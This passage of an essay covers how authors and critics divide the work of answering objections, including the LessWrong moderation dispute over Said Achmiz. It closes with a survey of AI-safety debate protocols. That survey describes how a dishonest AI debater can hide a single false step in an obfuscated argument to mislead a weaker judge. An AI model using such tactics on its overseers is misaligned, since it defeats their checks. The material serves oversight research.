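Alexander has increasingly given up debating in comment threads. He prefers email, or books and long posts in which people set out their best arguments. He says terrible discussions have often become manageable and productive without an audience. But onlookers don't see private discussions, so the original objection still looks unanswered unless a participant posts the result.

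It is also hard to know when to stop. Elliot Temple, who writes about rationality, used to give people whose arguments seemed bad a second chance, and sometimes a sixth or more, because their next argument might be good. Some debates continued until the other person quit. He learned a lot from this at first, but as he gained experience he heard fewer new arguments, and the debates took too much effort.

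### Ways to stop

LessWrong users call leaving an argument "tapping out", after the signal a wrestler gives to end a match. *Tapping Out*, by orthonormal, Grognor and Ruby, defines it as leaving because you don't expect your further comments to be worthwhile. Under this definition, the person leaving doesn't accept defeat, claim victory or get the last word.

The post *Leaving Orbit* recommends using its title phrase to end a discussion, instead of "tapping out", which means losing in a wrestling match. The phrase comes from workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality. The post's author wanted to avoid implying, among other things, "You have raised nothing worth answering" or "You have convinced me".

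One reader thought that any phrase for stopping without conceding would soon become a euphemism for losing. In a good jiu-jitsu gym, this reader said, tapping out counts as losing whatever the excuse, but it hardly matters because everyone does it all the time. Another preferred to compare discussion to two chess masters analyzing a position together, where either can stop when tired without anyone thinking less of them. A third pointed out that outsiders won't understand the phrase, and that people online can just leave.

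A writer at Econlib, an economics website, says that if you end a debate with "I can't think of anything else productive to say", your opponent may take it as proof that you can't answer. The writer recommends saying "Impasse" instead.

In *On Tapping Out* (2023), Screwtape, a LessWrong author with years of martial arts practice, asks people to let others leave an argument without shame and to treat an unclear attempt to leave as a real one. He wants those who leave to come back for another discussion. But he admits that when someone taps out after having every point refuted, he will still remember the refutations. Unanswered arguments remain just as convincing even if good manners keep people from jeering at the person who leaves.

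A neutral phrase has another disadvantage for a proposer with an audience, because it leaves out whether the proposer has an answer. People stay silent for very different reasons, and readers can't tell which from the silence alone. In a discussion under Yudkowsky's essay on debating manners, one commenter admitted to sometimes not replying because the counterargument was good and they didn't know what to say next. They had thought that "you could be right, I need to think about this more" would be an empty comment, but others disagreed. Another commenter had put off replies that might need a lot of work, because a short one was hard to justify.

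A proposer can separate these cases in a sentence or two:

| Situation | Possible wording in the invented case |
|---|---|
| No time | "I haven't worked through this and won't be able to before March. Please treat it as open." |
| No answer yet | "I've spent an hour on this and still don't know what would stop the model. I've added it to the post as an open problem." |
| Conceded | "You're right that the raters can't tell these explanations apart. I've withdrawn the claim that the scheme catches them." |

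"No time" is the easiest of these to misuse. A proposer who has spent an hour looking for an answer and failed to find one should say so, even if they also have no time to keep looking.

Partial concessions are useful too. The philosopher William MacAskill made some in his response to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He apologized for the delay, accepted that his sentence about controlling computing power was poorly worded, and was somewhat sympathetic to the complaint that his tone hadn't conveyed how alarmed he was. On the main issue, he said the critic had misunderstood him and referred to three other people who had already explained how. He didn't have to write his own explanation, and readers could still see which criticisms he accepted.

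Critics disagree about how hard to press for a concession. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one person who had won many arguments by whittling down an opponent's position warned that demanding an admission of defeat would most likely undo that work, and thought it better to let people keep their dignity. Another replied that people who never feel defeated drift back to their old view. When a proposal is written down, its proposer can address both concerns by editing the text to withdraw the claim and explain why, without critics having to extract an admission in the comments.

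### Debate policies

Temple eventually published a debate policy, a written promise to debate anyone who meets certain conditions. The main condition is accepting a structure under which neither side can leave before taking certain steps. Anyone who thinks he is wrongly ignoring them can invoke the policy, and he expects his reputation to suffer if he breaks it.

Temple says the policy saves him time. He used to keep talking to people he thought were arguing badly, because even if he was right about that 99 percent of the time, this could be one of the exceptions. Now he stops, sometimes with no more than a link to the policy, because a critic with a good point can still use it. He keeps an older policy as a backup in case this one has a flaw, and he remains especially open to criticism of his debating rules. He says that the people he considered unserious don't want to agree to formal rules,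 and that nobody has abused the policy.

This works only if critics with good objections use the policy. If Temple stopped 200 discussions and was right 99 percent of the time, he would be wrong about two of them. He would learn of those mistakes only if the two critics were willing to read the policy and accept its rules. A busy researcher with a strong counterexample might refuse because it is too much trouble, and so might a troll. Temple would see both refusals but couldn't easily tell which came from the researcher.

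A policy saves less time for people who already leave arguments freely. Temple admits that it might take up more of their time, though he thinks they would benefit from being wrong less often. He suggests that famous people set stricter conditions. For someone proposing an alignment approach, a small version might be enough, such as a promise to answer any objection that names a claim the proposal depends on and describes a concrete case in which that claim fails. Writing such an objection would take a critic perhaps half an hour, and the proposer could ignore vaguer comments with less risk of missing something important.

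### What critics can do

Critics can mark a question as optional, as Sabien suggested, and still keep the objection on record by writing something like "No need to reply, but I'd look at this before running the experiment."

Critics can also put their most important reason first. In *Logical Rudeness*, the essay on debating manners, Yudkowsky complains about people who give a reason that isn't their real one and, when someone refutes it, move on to another, wasting the time spent on the first. Before posting, a critic can ask whether a complete answer from the proposer would change their mind. If not, a different objection should probably come first.

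It also helps when critics explain why they are asking a question. The critic who asked what would stop a model from learning to write explanations that score well could add, "I ask because human raters tend to prefer confident explanations, and the second model learns from them." This takes the critic another minute, but the proposer no longer has to guess the worry and may be able to answer it in a paragraph.

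### Where stopping becomes evasion

All of these methods can help someone avoid a criticism that deserves an answer. In *Logical rudeness* (1987), the philosopher Peter Suber used the term "logical rudeness" for responses that protect a speaker from having to address criticism. According to a passage quoted by Pw201 on the LessWrong reference page *Logical Rudeness*, the main kind uses a theory that explains why critics are mistaken or insane. Another kind treats criticism as behavior to explain instead of an argument to answer, for example by dismissing every pessimist as a cult member or every optimist as an employee protecting a salary. A theory may still be true even if its defenders behave this way.

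Yudkowsky broadened the term to cover other ways of derailing an argument. One person told him that it was fine to plan to build human-level AI in five years without working on making it safe, because all AI would automatically be ethical. When Yudkowsky made headway against that reason, the person argued instead that safety was clearly too hard, since Yudkowsky's institute hadn't solved it. When Yudkowsky argued against this second reason, the person went back to the first. Both reasons could have been worth discussing, but the person never admitted that either had been weakened.

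Yudkowsky also objects to people who weaken a claim without saying so. Someone might suggest that safety work is futile and then, under questioning, say that it has a 10 percent chance of being necessary, which is enough to justify funding it. He would still want to argue about both the 10 percent and the original, stronger claim. Proposers often have good reason to narrow a claim after a counterexample, but they should say that they have narrowed it so that critics know which version they are still defending.

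Pope behaved well by this standard. After learning that he had misread Yudkowsky, he put the correction in the post and presented his remaining disagreement as a response to the corrected argument. A proposer who stops debating should be just as open about having stopped. They can leave an objection unanswered and still believe the proposal, but if they repeat the disputed claim in a new post as though nobody had challenged it, critics have to raise the same objection again.

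People can also misuse the charge of logical rudeness. Under a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, a commenter wrote one sentence about their insistence on empirical evidence and linked to LessWrong's page on the term. The charge fits only partly. Barnett and colleagues repeatedly complained that the book lacked such evidence, but they also said it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence, and they spent a section disputing the book's theoretical arguments. Suber warned that dismissing criticism because the critic is rude is itself rude. Another reader had to ask the commenter which kind of evidence the essay had neglected. Someone else raised an objection that Barnett and colleagues could answer, arguing that some dangerous behavior may not appear until AI systems are much more capable, so its absence today proves little.

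## Forum rules and the dispute over whether authors owe replies

When an author stops replying, even politely, some readers will think the author still owed an answer. LessWrong's users and moderators argued for most of a decade about whether authors owe replies. The rules they tried shifted the burden of objections among authors, critics and moderators.

### What an author owes someone who asks

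Said Achmiz, a longtime LessWrong commenter who helped build an alternative interface for the site called GreaterWrong, often asked authors to define a term or give an example. In 2020 he asked what the word "authentic" meant in a post by a user called Vaniver. In the argument that followed, he wrote that authors are always obliged to respond to simple requests like this, and that one who doesn't "should be interpreted as ignorant". He thought an author could easily define a term if it was meaningful, or give an example of a phenomenon if it was real.

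Achmiz explained the same day that the reply didn't have to appear in the thread. The author could answer in a later post, link to an earlier answer, or endorse somebody else's. In *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), Achmiz's friend Zack Davis quotes him saying in 2023 that people should feel comfortable ignoring comments if they don't expect a reply to be productive. Davis thinks the two statements are compatible because Achmiz considers simple requests for definitions and examples productive.

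Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, rejected the duty to reply. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, he points out that critics can leave a discussion at any time and nobody blames them, while authors usually feel responsible for answering every criticism. Someone who keeps asking questions can therefore exhaust almost any author, good or bad. Habryka compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a website so many requests that it stops working. In the 2020 argument, he said that users interviewed about LessWrong complained most about the supposed duty to answer every question. He also thought it was the main reason Eliezer Yudkowsky had mostly stopped posting there.

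Wei Dai was puzzled by those complaints. He sometimes ignored questions himself and hadn't noticed any serious consequences. He wanted to try a norm under which people would at least indicate why they were ignoring something.

People on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, have taken positions between these. In *You don’t have to respond to every comment* (2022), Lizka, who worked on the forum, argued that replying should not be an obligation or even a strong norm, because some people would then waste time on replies and others would never post. Lizka knew someone who had agreed to pay their partner a fine for answering any comment in the first week after posting.

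The commenter Owen agreed that authors needn't answer everything, but wanted them to try to answer substantive comments. He compared a post with no replies to a talk where the speaker takes no questions, and said this was sometimes the right choice but still a loss. If everyone fully accepts silence, he argued, readers can assume that the author was busy and had a good response, and a pointed question may never get the attention it deserves. He would rather people wrote half as many posts and discussed each one properly. Another commenter replied that the philosopher William MacAskill found posting uncomfortable because of the comments. Owen wanted everyone to feel a little obligation to reply, but not an overwhelming one.

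Duncan Sabien argued for stronger protection for authors in an essay that compared persistent critics to Socrates. Socrates could ask what a word meant, admit to being a fool when someone said the answer was obvious, and ask again, without ever having to defend a position of his own. Sabien thought a community needs one or two people like this, but that too many will drive out the authors most sensitive to criticism. Critics then make up a larger share of those who remain, which makes writing less rewarding and drives out more authors. One reader said this matched their experience of running a summer program for the community, which they left after two years.

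Sabien's argument is about how many authors a forum keeps, while Davis's main reply is about whether the critics are right. A critic who has never built anything can still find a fatal flaw. But if an author leaves before writing the next proposal, nobody can find its flaws or benefit from its good parts. A forum can therefore lose useful work by losing either critics or authors.

The two sides agree more than their long dispute suggests. Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong moderator who later restricted Achmiz, accepted that an author's failure to give examples is evidence about whether the idea is sound. Another user, clone of saturn, suggested that readers should trust the post less, rather than consider its author ignorant. The essayist Gwern, who thought LessWrong needed more requests for examples, said an author who has no examples should admit that the idea is speculative.

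That admission takes a few seconds. If authors owed only a brief, honest statement of where things stood, a proposer with twenty comments could reply to them all in about forty minutes. If they had to keep replying until every critic was satisfied, it could take the forty hours in the workload model above. Arnold complained mainly about the later rounds, in which an author offered examples and Achmiz found them inadequate.

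It also matters which requests count as simple. Achmiz rejected the distinction between asking for clarification and asking for justification, because he thought a question became a criticism only if the author couldn't answer it. In alignment debates, the two kinds of request can take very different amounts of time to answer. A proposer can say in a sentence whether the second model sees the action, but may need weeks of experiments to show what stops the first model from writing false explanations. A proposer who can't answer the second question this month may still know everything a reader would expect them to know.

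A critic can sometimes make an objection easier to answer by saying more. Another reader of Vaniver's post explained how its argument depended on the undefined word, and Vaniver found that more useful than Achmiz's question. But Vaniver pointed out that this reader had guessed correctly what was wrong with the post. An incorrect detailed guess could have been worse than a vague request to say more, because the author would have had to correct it.

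### What the moderators tried

The moderators began by arguing with Achmiz. Habryka lists four long threads: about 32,000 words in 2018, 35,000 over a New Year's holiday, 64,000 in 2023, and 61,000 shortly before the ban. Together they total 192,000 words, or nearly 13 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Habryka spent about a hundred hours on Achmiz in most years. He estimates that the 2023 decision alone took two and a half weeks of staff time, worth around $10,000 at industry salaries. He had suggested paying Achmiz between $10,000 and $100,000 to comment less or differently.

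Achmiz replied that the moderators had started most of these long threads and kept them going. Even if he is right, the hours spent show how much time it can take to decide whether an author must answer a question. A moderator can spend a week trying to settle that, whereas an author who ignores the question may lose some credibility.

Since 2018, LessWrong has also let users with 50 karma ban a commenter from their personal blog posts, and users with 2,000 karma do so on their front-page posts. According to Davis, eight users had banned Achmiz. A ban takes an author almost no time and spares them the work of answering that critic, but it also deprives other readers of the critic's objections.

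Dai also worried that readers would misinterpret a lack of criticism, because they can't tell whether nobody found a flaw in a post or the author has banned the people most likely to find one. In cryptography, he said, finding a flaw in a new idea often takes hundreds of hours, and he had needed months or years to find problems in his own work on decision theory. Banning a few highly motivated critics could therefore make it much less likely that anyone would find an important flaw. He suggested letting authors collapse a critic's comments instead, so that readers could still open them.

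Arnold thought Sabien's essay was a thinly veiled attempt to turn people against Achmiz, who could not reply beneath it because Sabien had banned him. Arnold still supported letting authors ban commenters, but wanted everyone to be able to comment on posts that tried to change the norms of the whole site.

In 2023 Arnold limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week, for three months. Three comments were enough to raise an objection, hear the answer and respond, which Arnold considered the useful part of most exchanges. Achmiz could continue the following week or write his own post.

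In the workload model, where *p* is the chance that an answer draws another objection, a critic with no limit raises 1/(1 − *p*) objections on average. If the limit is three and the critic doesn't return the next week, the average is 1 + *p* + *p*². The limit reduces the average from 2 objections to 1.75 if *p* is 0.5, and from 10 to 2.71 if *p* is 0.9. It saves a lot of time with a very persistent critic but little with an ordinary one. It saves none when twenty people each raise one objection, as in the invented case.

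One user put the chance that a limit of three comments would have a good immediate effect at 90 percent, but feared that it would also prevent the best conversations. This user's best discussions with friends ran to about thirty comments, as each person shared a model or an experience and the other responded. Some flaws only become visible after the author has answered several questions, so the limit could leave them undiscovered.

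Achmiz proposed telling everyone who writes a comment that authors don't have to reply. He argued that if the moderators were so worried he might make people believe authors had to reply, they should first tell people otherwise. Habryka thought a permanent notice would exaggerate the importance of a norm that rarely came up unless Achmiz or a few other users were involved. Arnold liked a narrower version, which would remind users that they could move on after repeatedly downvoting and answering the same person. Achmiz thought that could work.

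This seems a better first step than a ban. It would not burden critics, and it would address Habryka's worry that most authors never see the threads where moderators say authors may ignore questions. It might help less with onlookers, who can know that an author was free not to reply and still suspect that the author had no answer.

Habryka thought Achmiz behaved better for a few months after the limit expired. Then Achmiz again criticized authors who banned their critics. Habryka took this as a call for others to punish those authors, while Achmiz said he had only argued for his views. *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, published on August 22, 2025, announced a three-year ban from the whole site. Habryka had considered putting a permanent warning on Achmiz's profile instead, but thought many people would find it cruel.

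### The case against the ban

Achmiz challenged Habryka's comparison with a seminar, where someone who keeps asking easily answered questions soon loses respect. He invited readers to find all the comments in which he had asked for examples and count how often anyone had readily supplied them, because the comparison would fail if people rarely had.

A low count would support both sides. It could mean that many authors had made claims they couldn't illustrate, as Achmiz suspected. It would also mean that his short questions had often taken a lot of work to answer, which was Habryka's complaint. To separate the two, someone would have to check how many authors eventually produced good examples and how long they took.

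Habryka reported that authors disliked seeing commenters tear apart a point their argument didn't depend on. Davis notes that authors could have this complaint even when the commenters were right. A correction to a minor point still helps readers who might otherwise believe the error.

This is a good reason to let the critic post the correction, but a weaker reason to expect the author to discuss it. A proposer with ten hours may do best to accept a minor correction in one line and spend the time on a claim the proposal depends on. Davis, too, says it is Habryka's prerogative whether to answer the essay.

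Davis also considers the difference in effort between asking and answering irrelevant. Asking is usually easier because checking a claim is usually easier than producing one. Davis concludes that the rewards already match the work, since an honest author gains from learning about a flaw, readers can vote down bad questions, and a thorough answer tends to earn more karma than the question did.

But karma doesn't give a proposer more time to reply. A proposer who welcomes all twenty objections and expects generous votes for every answer may still have time for only a quarter of the work. Davis is right that an unanswered question shouldn't count as a victory for the critic, but if some onlookers count it as one anyway, as Sabien expects, the author still loses credibility.

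Davis's strongest argument is that bans by individual authors were enough. Such bans seemed a good solution to Lukas Gloor, who had found Achmiz's questions very off-putting. In 2024 Gloor added that he had liked several of Achmiz's comments over the past year and couldn't remember any that bothered him. A site-wide ban also took Achmiz's criticism away from authors who wanted it. Davis had once revised a passage through several rounds of Achmiz's objections and finally cut a favorite analogy, which made the passage less engaging but clearer.

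The evidence that Achmiz had driven many authors away was also weaker than Habryka suggested. Habryka had named the blogger Scott Alexander and the writer Jacob Falkovich among the authors he believed Achmiz had discouraged. Alexander told Davis he had no direct opinion of Achmiz, though he later said he trusted Habryka's memory of a conversation they might have had in 2019. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his negative impression had become positive. Sabien, however, had kept an essay off LessWrong because of Achmiz. Habryka said he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors.

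Author bans didn't stop disputes from taking up moderators' time, because Achmiz kept objecting to the bans and the moderators kept responding. Davis found these objections reasonable, including the ones Achmiz posted on his own page when he could no longer reply elsewhere. The moderators could have saved much of their time by leaving his objections unanswered, as Arnold advised authors to do.

Dai predicted that discouraging quick criticism would produce "less criticism not better criticism", since critics already had little to gain. Habryka, who writes many critical comments himself, disagreed. He said he was much more likely to comment when he didn't expect a long, draining thread, and that many other critics had told him the same. He also thought LessWrong rewarded criticism well, partly because its front page now displays popular comments, so a critic can get credit even when the criticized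 post ranks low.

The first reactions gave each of them some support. One critic said he would deactivate his account in protest, and several people who favored or accepted the ban begged him to stay because they valued his criticism. Another person, who had once been afraid to comment, said Achmiz accounted for about an eighth of their decision to drift away and that they were now more likely to return.

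A good way to test the two predictions would be to take posts on similar subjects from before and after August 2025 and have specialists list their important flaws. If commenters found a smaller share of those flaws after the ban, Dai would be right about the loss. Testing Habryka's prediction also requires counting returning authors and critics, since a forum can have fewer objections per post but more posts worth examining. Comparing the number of comments in each period would be a poor test, because public interest in AI has also changed how many people use the site.

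The ban soon raised the question of whether Habryka himself owed replies. A user called Sting posted a question asking which top authors Achmiz had driven away. Habryka removed it from the site's public listings and moved it under his announcement. He had spent more than 60 hours on the announcement to avoid arguing the case repeatedly, and expected a series of new posts to take up another hundred hours of his time. Davis replied that other people could discuss the ban without Habryka. Habryka agreed, but wanted anyone writing a new post to mention the effort he had already made, because many readers would take his silence as an admission that he was wrong.

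Any author might reasonably ask for that context, but few could also move the question somewhere less visible. Davis objected that a moderator's convenience did not justify moving it. Letting moderators limit arguments about their own decisions saves them time but makes it harder for readers to discover their mistakes.

### Rules that ration both sides

A rule that applies to everyone avoids some of these disputes, because moderators don't have to judge a particular critic. It can still shift burdens onto people it wasn't meant for.

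| Rule | Whose time it saves | Who does more work | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits for low-karma users | Readers and moderators | Newcomers, who must wait | Correct but unpopular objections |
| A length limit on rebuttals | Reviewers | Authors, who must choose and condense | Answers to lesser objections |
| A limit on objections per reviewer | Authors | Reviewers, who must rank their points | A fatal flaw the reviewer ranked too low |
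| Critiques only as full posts | Authors | Critics | Quick questions and small corrections |

LessWrong automatically limits how often users can post and comment based on their karma. According to *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, as of January 2025, users with less than 5 karma could write three comments a day and two posts a week, while those with negative karma could write one comment a day and one post every two weeks. Stricter limits applied only if several people had downvoted the user, so that one angry reader couldn't silence someone.

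Users still saw problems with the system. One warned that correct but unfamiliar claims attract disagreement and then downvotes, and that comments few people notice push a user's well-received ones out of the recent total. The user sarcastically advised answering a bad comment with a strong downvote instead of a reply. A moderator agreed that voters have trouble judging technical comments, and that requiring several downvoters doesn't work well, because people who write more collect more downvoters even when most readers like their comments.

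The limit for newcomers also applies under their own posts. If the invented proposer is new to the site, twenty critics can object within an hour, but the proposer needs seven days to post twenty replies. A few upvotes on the proposal would lift the limit. Without them, readers could mistake a delay caused by the rules for a lack of answers. In *LW account restricted ok for me but not sure about LessWrong*, a commenter pointed out that an author might have been unable to answer a comment on her own post. In *What’s with all the bans recently*, a moderator preferred limits to bans partly because limits let people join discussions of their own posts. Exempting all authors' replies under their own posts would serve that aim better.

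Conferences can limit the length of each side's argument. A rebuttal limit like CHI's saves reviewers reading time, but it doesn't shorten the experiments an author needs to run, and condensing a long answer takes time too. The limit may help authors mainly because every reviewer knows about it, so a reviewer who sees that the author used all the available space has less reason to treat a missing answer as a concession.

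A word limit on reviews may not save authors much work, because a short objection can take a long time to answer. The question about false explanations in the invented case has only 16 words, so it would fit within almost any limit. Reviewers might also meet the limit by cutting the explanation that makes an objection clear. Limiting the number of objections would control the author's workload more directly. If three reviewers could raise three each, the author would have at most nine to answer. But a reviewer with four might leave out the most important one, so the rule should let reviewers add a possibly fatal flaw beyond the limit.

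Asking critics to write full posts moves much more of the work to them. They have to explain the proposal, give their reasons and consider likely replies, which saves the author from guessing what they mean. Readers often reward this work. The moderators note that for a long time the most upvoted post on LessWrong was a critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. For the same reason, Habryka encourages good commenters to develop their comments into posts. He also tried having authors and critics publish written dialogues, but these were hard to read and arrange.

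If raising an objection means spending three hours on a post, a critic will often let a small error stand, and may also drop a serious objection that has only a modest chance of being right. This can leave the author worse off, since a one-minute question might have exposed the problem before anyone built the scheme. A forum could keep quick questions and still limit the work by letting each critic ask one. The author would only be expected to say whether it is answered, open or conceded, and the forum would ask critics who want to go further to write a post.

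## Debate protocols designed to limit the cost of checking

Alignment researchers have used mathematical models to study how little checking a debate needs when two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. They hope to use such debates to train AI on tasks whose results are too complicated for people to check directly, such as a long contract or a large change to a program. In these models, as with vague proposals on a forum, the critic often has to do more work. A liar can split a false claim into hard steps faster than an honest opponent can find the faulty step.

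In what follows, Alice defends an answer and Bob attacks it. The judge is a person, or a program trained to imitate one.

### Recursive debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the basic game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying in this game would be harder than refuting a lie, but said that only experiments could show whether it was.

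Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. She must also say how many of them are in the lower half of the range. Bob points to the half with the wrong count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to do some simple arithmetic and check whether that number is prime, instead of checking a million numbers.

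Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, such debates can settle any question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took (a class of problems called PSPACE). The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob needs this power to find the correct count for each half. Without it, he could still quickly count the primes below a million, but no known method is fast enough to count those below a number with hundreds of digits.

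*AI safety via debate* also includes a small test in which two programs, the debaters, took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a third program, the judge. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one it had chosen in advance. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent when the pixels were chosen at random. The debaters could search possible moves by brute force, so the test provides little evidence about questions that are hard for the debaters themselves.

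The game removes the advantage of a Gish gallop. Competitive human debaters lose points for leaving an argument unanswered, but here Bob wins by exposing a flaw in any one of Alice's arguments, however many she has made. A debater who abandons one line of argument for another also loses. Irving and colleagues admitted that this rule is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk.

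### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on people debating physics problems under rules like these. They chose judges who got full marks on a short reasoning test but missed at least one easy physics question.

Their team found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater used an ambiguous word and later changed its meaning, the opponent could question one of that debater's teammates who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. But the team had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that is very hard to locate. A dishonest debater could often build one. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false, but could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

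Barnes and Christiano describe how to build a long argument with exactly one false step. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has about a 50 percent chance of being true. She then asserts that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these assertions is false, but Alice doesn't need to know which. She can split both assertions in the same way, which gives four steps, still with exactly one false. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 steps.

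If an argument depends on all of its 1,000 steps and one is faulty, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1 percent chance of finding the fault. A 95 percent chance requires checking 950 steps, which takes 95 hours at six minutes per step.

The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments had about 30 steps with less than half of each written out. One reader suggested that Bob could start a second debate about whether Alice's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may rest on experience, such as a feeling that an approach will get messy, which is hard to defend step by step. The trials show that people can build obfuscated arguments, but not how often a fresh expert would miss the flaws, because nobody had systematically tested this.

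Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw in it if its conclusion were wrong. The argument has to be either short enough to search or robust, meaning that its conclusion can be wrong only if many of its steps are.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires arguments short enough to write out in full. One debater, Alice, writes down every step. The other, Bob, points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each takes six minutes to check, Bob may spend 100 hours reading, while the judge spends six minutes. If a step is false, Bob wins as long as he recognizes it.

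Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest debater needs only slightly more computing than the written argument takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The proof assumes that both debaters can predict very accurately what a human would say about any step.

People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol has debaters estimate how likely a human is to agree with them. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because she thinks its method is flawed. She has to state how likely a human is to agree that it is flawed, say 75 percent. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75 percent.

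This version needs another assumption, which is that small shifts in human judgment don't add up to a large shift in the conclusion. If the chance of a "yes" to each question moves by at most one percentage point, the chance of a "yes" at the end may move by at most *K* points. The honest side then wins at least 60 percent of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that figure. The number of human ratings is fixed for a given *K*, but it isn't small. Even with *K* equal to 1, the published protocol asks for about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. (A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.)

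The need to write everything down is a more basic limit. A programmer would have to document why each piece of code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. An AI system may also reach a correct answer through shortcuts that would take far too long to justify to a person.

The judge's reading time matters much less. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measured it in bits, or single yes-or-no values. If Alice's argument is a calculation with 1,024 elementary steps, the judge needs to read only 13 bits. Ten bits give the location of the step Bob disputes, and three give its two inputs and its result. The debaters in this model again have unlimited computing power, so finding the step takes Bob no effort.

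### Prover–estimator debate

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced a protocol with a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob, who doesn't have to find the faulty step.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
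4. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim.
5. When the subclaims are simple enough, the judge decides whether the last one is true.

Alice starts with a small reward that depends on how well Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. After that, she earns points in proportion to the error when Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she named, and loses points when she names the wrong direction. The judge's verdict shows the error in the last round. In earlier rounds, the protocol finds it by comparing Bob's estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its subclaims imply, so he can't strongly doubt a claim and then accept everything that supports it.

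Bob's only task is to assign probabilities, because he can do this even when he can't locate the error. If he knows that an error exists but not where, he can spread his doubt over all the steps. Alice then has to show that he has put too much or too little doubt on a particular step, and she can't do that reliably if she doesn't know where the error is either.

In a one-round version of the 1,000-step example, Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. He therefore gives every step a 99.9 percent chance of being true. (He has to say that the steps are linked. If they were independent, the whole argument would have a 37 percent chance of being right, although Bob is sure it is wrong.) Alice picks a step at random and says that Bob's estimate is too low. She is right 999 times in 1,000 and gains 0.001 each time. The other time she loses 0.999. Her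 average gain is:

(0.999 × 0.001) − (0.001 × 0.999) = 0

Alice gains nothing from the lie, even though nobody has found the faulty step. If she knew where it was, she could beat Bob's estimates by pointing to it. But the proof assumes that Bob has somewhat more computing power than Alice and can consult her strategy, so he could have used what she knew when making his estimates.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 steps are true and Bob gives the same estimates. Alice can pick any step, say that the estimate is too low, and gain 0.001 every time, whereas a lying Alice averages 0. This difference is so small that it would take about 3,000 debates to have a 95 percent chance of catching the liar even once. Bob can therefore obstruct a correct argument almost as well as a false one by putting a tiny doubt on every step.

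To rule this out, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the chance of error in each subclaim is at most ε, the chance of error in the conclusion is at most ρ × ε. In the 1,000-step argument, an error of 0.001 per step was enough to overturn the conclusion completely, so ρ is 1,000. If the conclusion rests instead on a majority of studies, and two thirds of them support it, ρ is about 4. Bob can't reject that conclusion without being badly wrong about at least one study, and Alice can pick that study.

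Without stability, an honest Alice may be unable to win. She must also know the right answers to her own subclaims. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues didn't need stability to prove that the protocol doesn't reward lying. If every way of splitting a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim, which loses a good answer without rewarding a false one. They therefore call stability a requirement for usefulness and not for safety.

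The guarantee against lying also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on some of them. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so in practice Alice would have to halve the 1,000-step argument ten times instead of presenting it all at once. The proof constructs Bob's strategy using a procedure that needs the correct answers, which nobody has. It therefore shows that a good strategy exists, but training would have to find it.

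An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they are co-authors of the July 2026 version.

### The October 2026 protocol

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. Bob calculates how easily errors in her answers could change the conclusion. If this sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and Alice splits that one next. The judge checks the final subclaim.

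Bob doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true. Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a subject support her claim. If she says that 66 do, at least 17 of those 66 subclaims must be false before she loses her majority. If she says that 50 do, one false subclaim is enough. The table shows what random checking achieves in both cases if Alice lies about only that minimum number.

| Alice's argument | Fewest false subclaims | Chance that one check finds a lie | Checks for a 95% chance |
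|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 steps are true | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 of 50 | 2% | 48 |
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 of 66 | 26% | 10 |

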